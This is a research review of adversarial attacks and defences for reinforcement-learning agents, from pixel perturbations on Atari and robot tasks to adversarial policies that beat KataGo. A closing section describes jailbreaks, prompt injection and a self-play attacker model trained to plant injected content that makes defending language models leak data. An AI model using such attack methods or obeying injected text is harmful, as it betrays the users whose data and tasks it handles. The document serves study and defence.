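On Road Runner, a four-step PGD attack with perturbations of about 1/255 cut an ordinary agent's average score from 9,407 to 0, but the student's only from 11,920 to 9,293. Without an attack, the student sometimes did worse than the ordinary agent, scoring 113 on Bank Heist compared with 222. Fischer and colleagues also trained students whose chosen action provably stays the same under small changes to the observation. The average certified change exceeded one brightness level per pixel in all five games, but the Pong score fell from 20.2 to 5.1.

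### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues formulated the problem generally in a 2020 paper. Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Their state-adversarial version adds an attacker who replaces each state s with an observation ŝ from a perturbation set B(s). The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the environment continues from s. Defending against an opponent who changes the true state through its own moves is a different problem.

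For a fixed policy π, the value of a state under the worst attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where p gives the probability of each next state and R the reward. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to the true worst-case value, so evaluating a given policy is straightforward in small problems.

Finding the best policy is harder when an attacker can alter the agent's observations. In a three-state example, the attacker makes the states look like one another, and the policy that is best without an attack earns no reward. A policy that acts at random does better because its choices don't depend on what it observes. Sometimes no single policy that uses only the current observation is best in every state.

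The paper does bound the damage. The most value that any state can lose to the attacker is at most

α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest |R|)

D_TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a perturbation changes a policy's action probabilities from 90% left and 10% right to 60% left and 40% right, the distance is 0.3.

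The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, although no policy can lose more than 200. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the policy shifts by less than about 0.01. It is mainly useful as a guide to what training should penalise.

### Penalising changes in the policy

SA-PPO adds such a penalty to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, while keeping each change to the policy small. Total variation is hard to compute for many policies, but it is never more than √(KL/2), so the penalty uses the KL divergence instead:

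κ · average over visited states s of [ max over ŝ in B(s) of KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ)) ]

The weight κ sets the strength of the penalty. As in TRADES, the penalty measures how much the output changes under perturbation, so computing it doesn't require the right answer. If a robot draws one joint's movement from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a perturbation moves the mean by 0.1, the KL divergence is ½ · (0.1/0.2)² = 0.125, so the total variation is at most 0.25. SA-DQN applies the same idea to Q-networks.

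Training can search for the worst perturbed observation ŝ with PGD or use a convex relaxation to bound the network's outputs over the whole perturbation set. These bounds tend to overestimate the worst case. RADIAL, by Oikarinen and co-workers, builds an adversarial loss from such bounds and adds it to the ordinary loss.

### Estimating the worst-case value

A consistent policy can still be risky, because the penalty penalizes harmless and disastrous changes of action alike. WocaR, by Liang and co-workers, therefore trains a second value estimate, for the return the agent would get if an attacker kept pushing it towards the worst action the attacker could induce. The policy learns from a mixture of the two estimates and a consistency penalty, without extra play against an attacker.

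Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, change the Q-learning error itself. Their method, CAR-DQN, minimises

max over ŝ in B(s) of | r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a) |

and gives more weight to the examples with the largest errors. They argue that robustness need not cost any clean reward. If no allowed perturbation turns a state into one with a different best action, the policy that is best without an attack is also best under attack, and training only has to learn it accurately everywhere. They present evidence that exceptions are rare in complex tasks.

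The next table gives their average Atari scores under ten-step PGD attacks. All the robust agents trained on perturbations of up to 1/255. The table lists SA-DQN separately for each way of finding the worst observation, and the last three methods use relaxations.

| Agent | Bank Heist, clean | 1/255 | 5/255 | Road Runner, clean | 1/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1,317 | 22 | 0 | 41,492 | 0 | 0 |
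| SA-DQN, PGD | 1,249 | 966 | 1 | 33,380 | 20,482 | 0 |
| SA-DQN, relaxation | 1,236 | 1,232 | 1,030 | 46,372 | 44,960 | 3,074 |
| RADIAL | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,093 | 46,224 | 45,990 | 23,248 |
| WocaR | 1,315 | 1,312 | 1,094 | 43,686 | 45,636 | 6,538 |
| CAR-DQN | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,191 | 49,398 | 49,456 | 15,592 |

At the perturbation budget used in training, every method that uses a relaxation keeps almost all of its clean score. The methods differ more at larger budgets, where RADIAL is the most robust on Road Runner. These scores may be too favourable, because the PGD attack chooses each perturbation without planning ahead. RADIAL was also the quickest to train, taking about 12 hours compared with 27 for SA-DQN.

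### Learning the attacker

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that finding the worst attacker is a reinforcement learning problem. When the agent's policy is fixed, the agent and its environment together form a new environment for the attacker. The attacker's action is the perturbation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the attacker without access to the agent's gradients.

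A per-step attack such as maximal action difference (MAD) searches for the observation that changes the policy most at the current step. Suppose one perturbation makes a walking robot swing its leg much too high, which lowers its score by 1 point, while another tilts it slightly and makes it fall twenty steps later, which lowers its score by 500. MAD selects the first because it changes the immediate action more, and so misses the more damaging perturbation that a well-trained attacker would find.

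Li and colleagues compared attacks on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where the robots earn reward mainly by moving forward. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d and 0.15 for the four-legged Ant. In the table, Robust Sarsa is a per-step attack guided by an estimate of long-term reward, and SA-RL is the learned attacker. PA-AD, by Sun and co-workers, learns which way to push the agent's action, then uses an FGSM step to compute the perturbation.

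| Agent | Clean | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,622 | 4,628 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,875 | 4,907 | 4,833 | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,381 | 5,329 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 5,367 | 5,217 | 5,114 | 4,396 | 4,227 | 2,355 |

PA-AD cuts the undefended Walker2d agent's reward by 93%, but a test with MAD alone would suggest that even this agent is robust. The negative scores on Ant fit the 2021 paper's observation that earlier attacks made a robot stop, while learned attacks made it run the wrong way.

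Some of this weakness would exist without neural networks. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent on a small grid that uses a table of exact values instead of a network. An attacker who shifts its observed position by one cell can repeatedly send it into a trap. A smoother network would not help, because the agent's route is safe only if it knows exactly where it is. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, make the same point with two bridges, a short, narrow one that is best in clear weather and a long, wide one that is best in fog. Such cases are exceptions to the argument that agents can become robust without losing performance, so that argument is more convincing for faint pixel changes than for errors in position.

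Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), the defence in the 2021 paper, works as follows:

1. Freeze the agent and train the attacker to reduce its reward.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the agent on the observations that the attacker perturbs.
3. Repeat, so that each adapts to the other.

During the second step, the agent never sees the true state, but it can infer something about it from past observations and actions. The paper therefore gives the agent a network with memory and reports that this makes it more robust. The attacker becomes hard to train when observations contain many values, so PA-ATLA uses PA-AD as the attacker. On Ant, PA-AD learns a direction in the space of 8 action values instead of a perturbation of 111 observed values.

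### Training without a separate attacker

Alternating training needs about twice as much play. It also fits poorly with off-policy algorithms, which need less play because they reuse experience from earlier versions of the policy. The attacker has to learn from the behaviour of the current agent. In June 2025, Nakanishi and colleagues proposed a way around this called VALT. The attacker's reward is the agent's with the sign reversed, so for a fixed policy the attacker's value estimate is also the agent's with the sign reversed. Training can therefore choose perturbations using the estimate that it already has:

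probability of showing ŝ ∝ exp(−V(s, ŝ)/τ)

V(s, ŝ) is the agent's expected return if the true state is s and the agent sees ŝ. If two observations would lead to returns of 10 and 8, then with τ = 1 the attacker shows the first 12% of the time and the more harmful second one 88% of the time. With a smaller τ, the attacker shows the more harmful observation even more often. VALT-SOFT trains a model to imitate this distribution. VALT-EPS mixes the worst observation that PGD can find with random ones.

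The next table gives the average rewards in their tests, including the lowest average under any of eight attacks, four of them learned. The perturbation budgets are 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant and 0.05 for Walker2d. VALT builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. The "robust" versions of PPO and SAC add the consistency penalty.

| Method | Steps, HalfCheetah (millions) | HalfCheetah, clean | Worst | Walker2d, clean | Worst | Ant, clean | Worst |
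|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5 | 5,917 | −128 | 3,895 | 540 | 5,628 | −404 |
| Robust PPO | 5 | 5,613 | 2,839 | 4,323 | 281 | 5,543 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 10 | 5,082 | 3,504 | 3,948 | 2,359 | 5,433 | 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 10 | 5,137 | 3,235 | 3,370 | 1,625 | 5,350 | 2,700 |
| WocaR | 2 | 4,388 | 1,566 | 4,579 | 3,791 | 5,501 | −637 |
| SAC | 1 | 10,985 | −51 | 5,866 | 337 | 6,583 | −1,953 |
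| Robust SAC | 1 | 6,350 | 2,026 | 5,840 | 5,180 | 6,790 | 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 1 | 6,027 | 4,647 | 5,901 | 3,442 | 6,332 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 1 | 5,881 | 3,584 | 5,604 | 4,981 | 6,719 | 2,757 |

No method is best in every test. On HalfCheetah, VALT is clearly more robust and needs a tenth as much training experience as ATLA, but the simple penalty does better on Walker2d with SAC and on Ant with PPO. Results also vary between laboratories. At the same budget, WocaR's worst score on Ant is −637 in these tests and 1,830 in those by Li and colleagues.

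The HalfCheetah results are also evidence that making an agent robust can reduce its reward when there is no attack. Without an attack, the undefended SAC agent earns 10,985, while both VALT agents earn about 45% less. On the same task, Li's PPO version of CAR earned 5,053 without an attack, compared with 5,048 for ordinary PPO, and never fell below 4,860 under attack. But ordinary PPO earns about half as much as SAC on this task, so that comparison could not show how much reward a faster agent would lose by being made robust.

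### Choosing how hard to attack

The proportion of perturbed experience also matters. On Ant, training VALT-SOFT entirely on perturbed observations made the agent too pessimistic to learn properly, but an even mix of clean and perturbed experience generally worked well.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the strength of the attack at every step instead. A strong perturbation on open ground leaves the agent time to recover, but the same perturbation on a narrow bridge may make the task impossible. Their January 2026 method therefore picks the largest perturbation that still allows a return of at least

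worst + ρ · (normal − worst)

where "normal" is the return without an attack, "worst" is the return under the strongest attack, and ρ is a chosen fraction. If these returns are 100 and 20 and ρ is 0.6, the attack must leave 68 within reach. A learned value estimate predicts the return at each of 40 possible strengths.

Schott and colleagues fine-tuned a trained agent on only one task, HalfCheetah, using three random seeds. Agents trained against perturbations of one fixed strength resisted mainly that strength, much as Kurakin and colleagues had found with classifiers. Drawing the strength at random gave broader resistance, and the adaptive method with ρ = 0.6 did better still, both with and without an attack.

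### Teams that share a policy

Errors can also spread from one agent to another. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained four agents to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid. The agents share one policy, and each sees only a 5 × 5 window of cells. A wrong move by one agent can block a neighbour and hold up the whole team.

The first defence, Adv-PPO, trains on attacked inputs and adds the SA-PPO penalty and a second penalty for sensitivity to random noise. It keeps the checkpoint that performs best under attack. Ahmed computed the training attacks on a frozen, undefended policy because attacking the policy being trained made it almost deterministic within a few iterations, so it stopped exploring. The second defence fine-tunes the Adv-PPO policy with the MACER term, which rewards keeping the same preferred action under Gaussian noise.

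| Training | Clean success (%) | Average over 21 attack settings (%) | Worst setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |

The settings cover FGSM, PGD and three kinds of sensor noise. The undefended team did worst against FGSM at a budget of 0.20. At the same budget, it still had a 72.5% success rate against ten-step PGD, even when Ahmed took the worst of five restarts. In a classifier, a single-step attack that beats a multi-step one is a warning sign of gradient masking. Another possible reason here is that PGD may be better at changing each action without choosing changes that jam the team. The tests did not include a learned attacker, which could settle the question, so 77.5% is best read as an upper bound.

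Applying MACER afterwards, by training a new policy to copy the finished one, reduced the success rate on unperturbed observations to 57.5%. The copy made slightly different moves and reached situations its training data did not cover.

### Certified bounds on reward

A certificate would remove the doubt about untried attackers. In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended earlier certificates for average reward to a measure that also penalises unpredictable returns:

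(1/β) · log E[exp(β · return)], with β below zero

For β near zero, this is roughly the average return plus β/2 times the return's variance, so a more negative β means more aversion to risk.

The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before the agent acts. The noise makes the distributions for a clean and a perturbed observation overlap, which limits how much an attacker can change the outcome. For a perturbation budget ε, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This bound is 0.38 when ε equals σ, but it rises to 0.95 when ε is 4σ, which makes the robustness guarantee very weak.

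The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Earlier work by Kumar and co-workers gives this some support by reducing an attacker who spreads a fixed total budget over an episode to one who uses it all at the start. But small changes at every step soon add up. Perturbing 100 observations by an ℓ2 length of 0.02 each gives a total ℓ2 length of 0.2, which is 4σ for the noise used in the paper's spacecraft-landing task.

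Moderate risk aversion in training generally raised the certified bounds, but too much lowered them. In a machine-maintenance task, for example, a cautious policy repairs the machine early, so a small error in the observed wear is less likely to change its decision, but an overcautious policy wastes money on repairs.

### How to evaluate an agent

A sound evaluation reports the agent's clean reward, its lowest reward under a varied set of attacks, and the norm and budget of those attacks. The set should include attackers trained from scratch against each finished agent, because the agent has already adapted to any attacker used in its training.

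Testing an agent's robustness requires more than one learned attacker, because the result can depend on how the attacker was trained. When Nakanishi and colleagues used PPO to train the SA-RL and PA-AD attackers against the Robust PPO agent on Walker2d, the agent scored 4,101 and 3,967. When they trained the same two attackers with SAC, it scored 293 and 281. Per-step attacks are also useful, because a learned attacker can train badly. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS had its lowest score against PGD guided by the agent's own value estimate, and it scored above 5,200 against every learned attacker.

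Results vary so much between training runs that a single agent is weak evidence about a method. Li and colleagues trained 17 PPO agents and reported the median performance. The spread between episodes also matters. For example, VALT-SOFT's worst average on Ant is 2,757, with a standard deviation of 1,297.

For Atari agents, researchers can also report the share of frames in which they can prove that no allowed perturbation changes the agent's preferred action. A high share is strong evidence of resistance, but a low one may only mean that the proof method is too weak for the network. One CAR-DQN agent trained with PGD had a share of zero on Pong at a perturbation size of 1/255 and still got a perfect score under attack.

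## Attacks that adversarially trained agents miss

Atari agents trained with the SA-DQN penalty can keep nearly all of their Bank Heist score when an attacker changes every pixel value by up to 1/255, but they lose all of it when the image is rotated by 1.4 degrees. The perturbation set used in training does not include rotations, strange moves by an opponent or a rearranged room. How much these failures count against adversarial training depends on whether the training was meant to resist the attack and failed to generalise, or was never meant to resist it.

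### Natural changes to the picture

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) applied six simple changes to Atari frames: a combined change in brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, shifting, a slight change of perspective, and compression artefacts. One fixed setting applies to every frame, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. The rotations were between 1.4 and 5 degrees, and the shifts were at most two pixels in each direction.

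Norms exaggerate such changes, so Korkmaz measured them with LPIPS, the network-based measure of visual difference. She then measured the damage to the agent's score as

impact = (clean score − score under attack) / (clean score − lowest possible score)

so 0 means no harm and 1 means total collapse.

The natural changes did about as much damage to ordinary agents as Carlini-Wagner perturbations did, often at a smaller perceptual distance (LPIPS). In Pong, a change of perspective had an impact of 1.00 at a distance of 0.014, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 0.613 for the same impact. In Bank Heist, however, blur was more visible than the attack. The comparison somewhat favours the natural changes, because the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a norm and not LPIPS.

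The next table compares ordinary agents with two kinds of adversarially trained agent. SA-DDQN is a version of SA-DQN.

| Change | Bank Heist, ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong, ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
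| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adversarial training hardly helped, except against blur. But the table cannot show that it did harm, because Korkmaz used settings that already ruin an ordinary agent. Her claim that adversarially trained agents are more fragile rests on a separate test that varied the strength of the perturbations. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value made an adversarially trained agent collapse but barely affected an ordinary one. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as her settings suggest, even the smallest of these shifts is about three times the largest perturbation allowed in training. Size alone cannot explain the collapse, because the ordinary agent withstood the same shifts.

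Supporters of adversarial training can fairly reply that a method built for changes of 1/255 offers no guarantee against rotations or shifts, and that a defender who expects them can train on them. This reply is weaker for brightness changes, where the training seems to have introduced a weakness that ordinary agents do not have.

### How training moves the sensitivity

The brightness result fits an earlier finding in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021). Korkmaz computed the smallest Carlini-Wagner perturbations that change an agent's action and split them into spatial frequencies. High frequencies are fine patterns that vary from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies are broad, gradual changes, with a uniform brightness shift at frequency zero. In all three games tested, the perturbations for SA-DDQN agents had more of their energy at low frequencies than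 those for ordinary agents.

Blur removes fine detail, so the same shift might explain why the SA-DDQN agent resisted blur in Bank Heist. But RADIAL collapsed under the same blur, which suggests that this explanation doesn't hold generally.

The perturbations in the 2021 study were all smaller than 1/255, so the training failed here against perturbations it was meant to resist. Korkmaz describes this as overcoming a certified defence. But a valid certificate covers only the frames for which the proof succeeds, so the successful perturbations were presumably applied to other frames.

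She also set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much the agent's estimate of future reward fell. Adversarial training removed some sensitive areas, created others, and concentrated the sensitivity in fewer pixels. One measure of spread is the ℓ1 norm of the sensitivity map divided by its ℓ2 norm, which equals √n if n pixels are equally sensitive and the rest have no effect. In Pong, this ratio fell from 49.8 to 1.95, equivalent to going from about 2,480 equally sensitive pixels to about four.

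Adversarially trained agents still have some weaknesses. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2022) computed a perturbation from a single frame seen by an ordinary agent and added it to every frame seen by an SA-DDQN agent. As a control, she added random noise with the same ℓ2 norm.

| Game played by the SA-DDQN agent | Impact of random noise | Perturbation from the same game | Perturbation from another game |
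|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Bank Heist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

An attacker can therefore do serious damage without access to the defended agent, and sometimes without access to the game it plays. Korkmaz concludes that agents learn similar fragile features from different games. She chose a perturbation length at which random noise would be harmless, rather than matching the agents' training budget. The table therefore does not show how much of this damage is possible within that budget.

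Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported that robust training produces unstable directions that are disjoint from those of ordinary training and fluctuate more over time. This does not necessarily contradict the transfer result, because the two studies measured different things. Korkmaz (2024) looked for the main direction of sensitivity across many frames, and a perturbation can do harm without pointing in that direction.

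### Opponents trained to make an agent fail

An attacker can often influence an agent's observations only by acting in its environment. A pedestrian, for example, can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot edit its camera image. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) studies attackers of this kind, who control an opponent in a shared environment and can make only ordinary moves.

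The experiments used four games between simulated robots. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid robot takes a penalty kick against another. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The other two are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged robots. Each robot observes the position of its opponent's joints. The agents under attack had learned by self-play, which means training against copies or earlier versions of the players, for at least 680 million time steps.

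When the agent's policy is fixed, an attacker can learn to beat it through ordinary reinforcement learning, just as an attacker can learn to perturb its observations. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversarial policy for 20 million steps, using only the agent's actions and a reward for winning. In the game You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

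To test whether the adversary won by affecting what the runner saw, the researchers replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical position. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, although it lost 78% against a normal blocker. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since opponents that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games in this task.

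Fine-tuning the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but a runner fine-tuned only against the adversary no longer played well against a normal blocker. Fine-tuning against both opponents worked better, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose to 57%.

Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the fine-tuned runners, and these won at least as often as the original adversary had. Like the original, they lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner. The fine-tuning against one way of winning had not generalised to another. Gleave and colleagues still found this encouraging, because the new adversaries had to interfere physically rather than win through confusion alone. They proposed scaling up the defence by continually adding new opponents to a training population.

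A defence designed for one kind of attack may not work against another. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (2025) trains third parties in the environment to make an agent fail, and reports that a noise-based defence called CAMP had no effect on adversarial policies.

### Superhuman Go programs

The robots were not especially good at their games, which might have explained their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

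The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and used the copy's network to predict KataGo's replies. When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under computer scoring rules. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

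Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched program and found the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it has not learned to play Go well.

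More search helped KataGo only a little. The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The weakness also appears in two other superhuman programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

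### Defences for KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against the new networks, using about half the computation of its original training. It won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

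Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further, along with two others. They trained new attackers against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had received over twice as much adversarial training. A cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), 27% at 65,536. Another attacker used a "gift" attack, which leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, after which a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but was less effective against deeper search. The developers added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, but a new cyclic attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

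Their second defence trained the defender and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved defender. With enough search, the final defender lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. But the last adversary, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation and no access to the intermediate defenders, won 81% at 512 visits.

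The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play at a top human level, but a fine-tuned cyclic attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They still suspect self-play, because the agent's opponent has the same blind spot and never exploits it. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that mixing convolutional and transformer layers substantially reduced a cyclic adversary's success rate, which had been 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust but still vulnerable.

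KataGo's extra training had covered cyclic attacks but not the gift attack, so its vulnerability to new cyclic attacks is a clear failure to generalise. People see little difference between the cyclic variants and find them equally easy to defend against, but the networks had to learn each one separately.

Some evidence still favours adversarial training. Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and attacks came to require more. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help it. Wang and colleagues thought much more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might give full protection, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They also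 propose training methods that maintain a varied population of strategies, and defences that keep updating while an attacker is learning.

Later reports from human players contain no comparable measurements. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). That was ordinary strong play and shows how capable KataGo normally is. In August the former champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing messy, deliberately weak moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remarks suggest that the weakness persists, but they include no win rate.

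### Changes to the environment

An attacker can also alter the environment before the agent starts. The agent then correctly observes an unfamiliar situation. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies this in Overcooked, a game in which one agent controls two cooks who make and serve onion soup. The attacker can make up to three changes to the starting kitchen, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter or putting onions in a pot. Each altered kitchen could also arise in normal play.

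Their attack records how the agent plays in the normal kitchen and uses gradients to estimate how much each possible change would reduce the probability of the agent's usual actions. It then combines the changes whose estimated effects are largest. The next table shows the scores averaged over the six kitchen layouts they tested.

| Training | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
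| Ordinary self-play, with extra training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL, budget 1/255 | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Boosted Adversarial Training, after self-play | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Even random changes reduced the ordinary agent's score by 88%. RADIAL was not designed to resist this kind of attack, and Wang and Liu consider norm-based defences unsuitable for it. RADIAL helped a little, raising the score under attack from 18 to 44, but it lowered the score in the normal kitchen by a third.

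The paper proposes its own method, Boosted Adversarial Training. An agent that gets no reward in an altered kitchen has nothing to learn from, so the method first trains it to act there roughly as it would in the normal kitchen. Reinforcement learning then continues on a mixture of normal, randomly altered and adversarially altered kitchens. The trained agent did better than the ordinary one even without an attack.

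This supports the argument that adversarial training works when it targets the right threat. But the chosen changes still cut the improved agent's score by 61%. The attack ignores how one mistake leads to others, so an attack that accounted for this might do more damage.

An attacker can also remove some of the actions available to agents, which *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies in small poker games. An ensemble defence based on random removals gave an average reward of −2.64, no better than the −2.45 from standard training. Training on random removals may be too easy to prepare an agent for removals chosen by an attacker, just as random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations in training image classifiers. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a broader approach that chooses difficult combinations of environment and opponent for training.

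### Retraining the attacker after every defence

Testing an agent against the attacker used in training gives little evidence of how it will do against a new one. The table compares the win rates of known attackers with those of attackers trained against the finished defence. "Visits" measures how much the defender searches per move.

| Defence | Known attacker | Newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
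| Robot runner, fine-tuned | about 10% | at least as high as before the defence |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 91% at 512 visits; 65% at 4,096 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few percent | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

After each round of defence, a developer should freeze the agent and train new attackers against it. Some should start from the previous attacker, which quickly finds variants of a known weakness. Others should start from an early or untrained version, which is more likely to find a new weakness, as the gift attack shows. At least one attacker should be kept out of the training loop for the final test. For a program that searches, the results should include the attackers' win rates at several levels of search and the computation each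 attacker needed. If attacks need more computation after each round, the defence is improving even when the win rate stays high.

A defender can look robust only because its adversary was poorly trained. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their defenders, but the final adversary, which trained for longer, beat all of those defenders. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had probably become stuck during training.

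## Adversarial training of language models

Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training its adversaries, and developers now do something similar with language models. A language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get harmful help that the model would normally refuse to give. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads while working for someone else. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of cases in which an attack works.

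### Results from 2026

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model by self-play against a varied group of defending models. In each round, the attacker may change one thing the defender will read, such as a search result. It tests drafts on the defender, then submits a final version. The attacker earns a reward if that version achieves its goal, such as leaking private data, and the defender earns one if it resists and still finishes its task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models. OpenAI used many defenders because an attacker trained against only one tended to settle on a narrow kind of attack.

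The finished attacker, GPT-Red, supplied attacks for training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which was trained without attacks from such a strong automated attacker. GPT-Red's injections into material that GPT-5.6 reads succeeded less than 4% of the time. Robustness was lower, between just over 50% and 89%, on attacks and kinds of task held out of training. These tests were deliberately harder because they included the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks.

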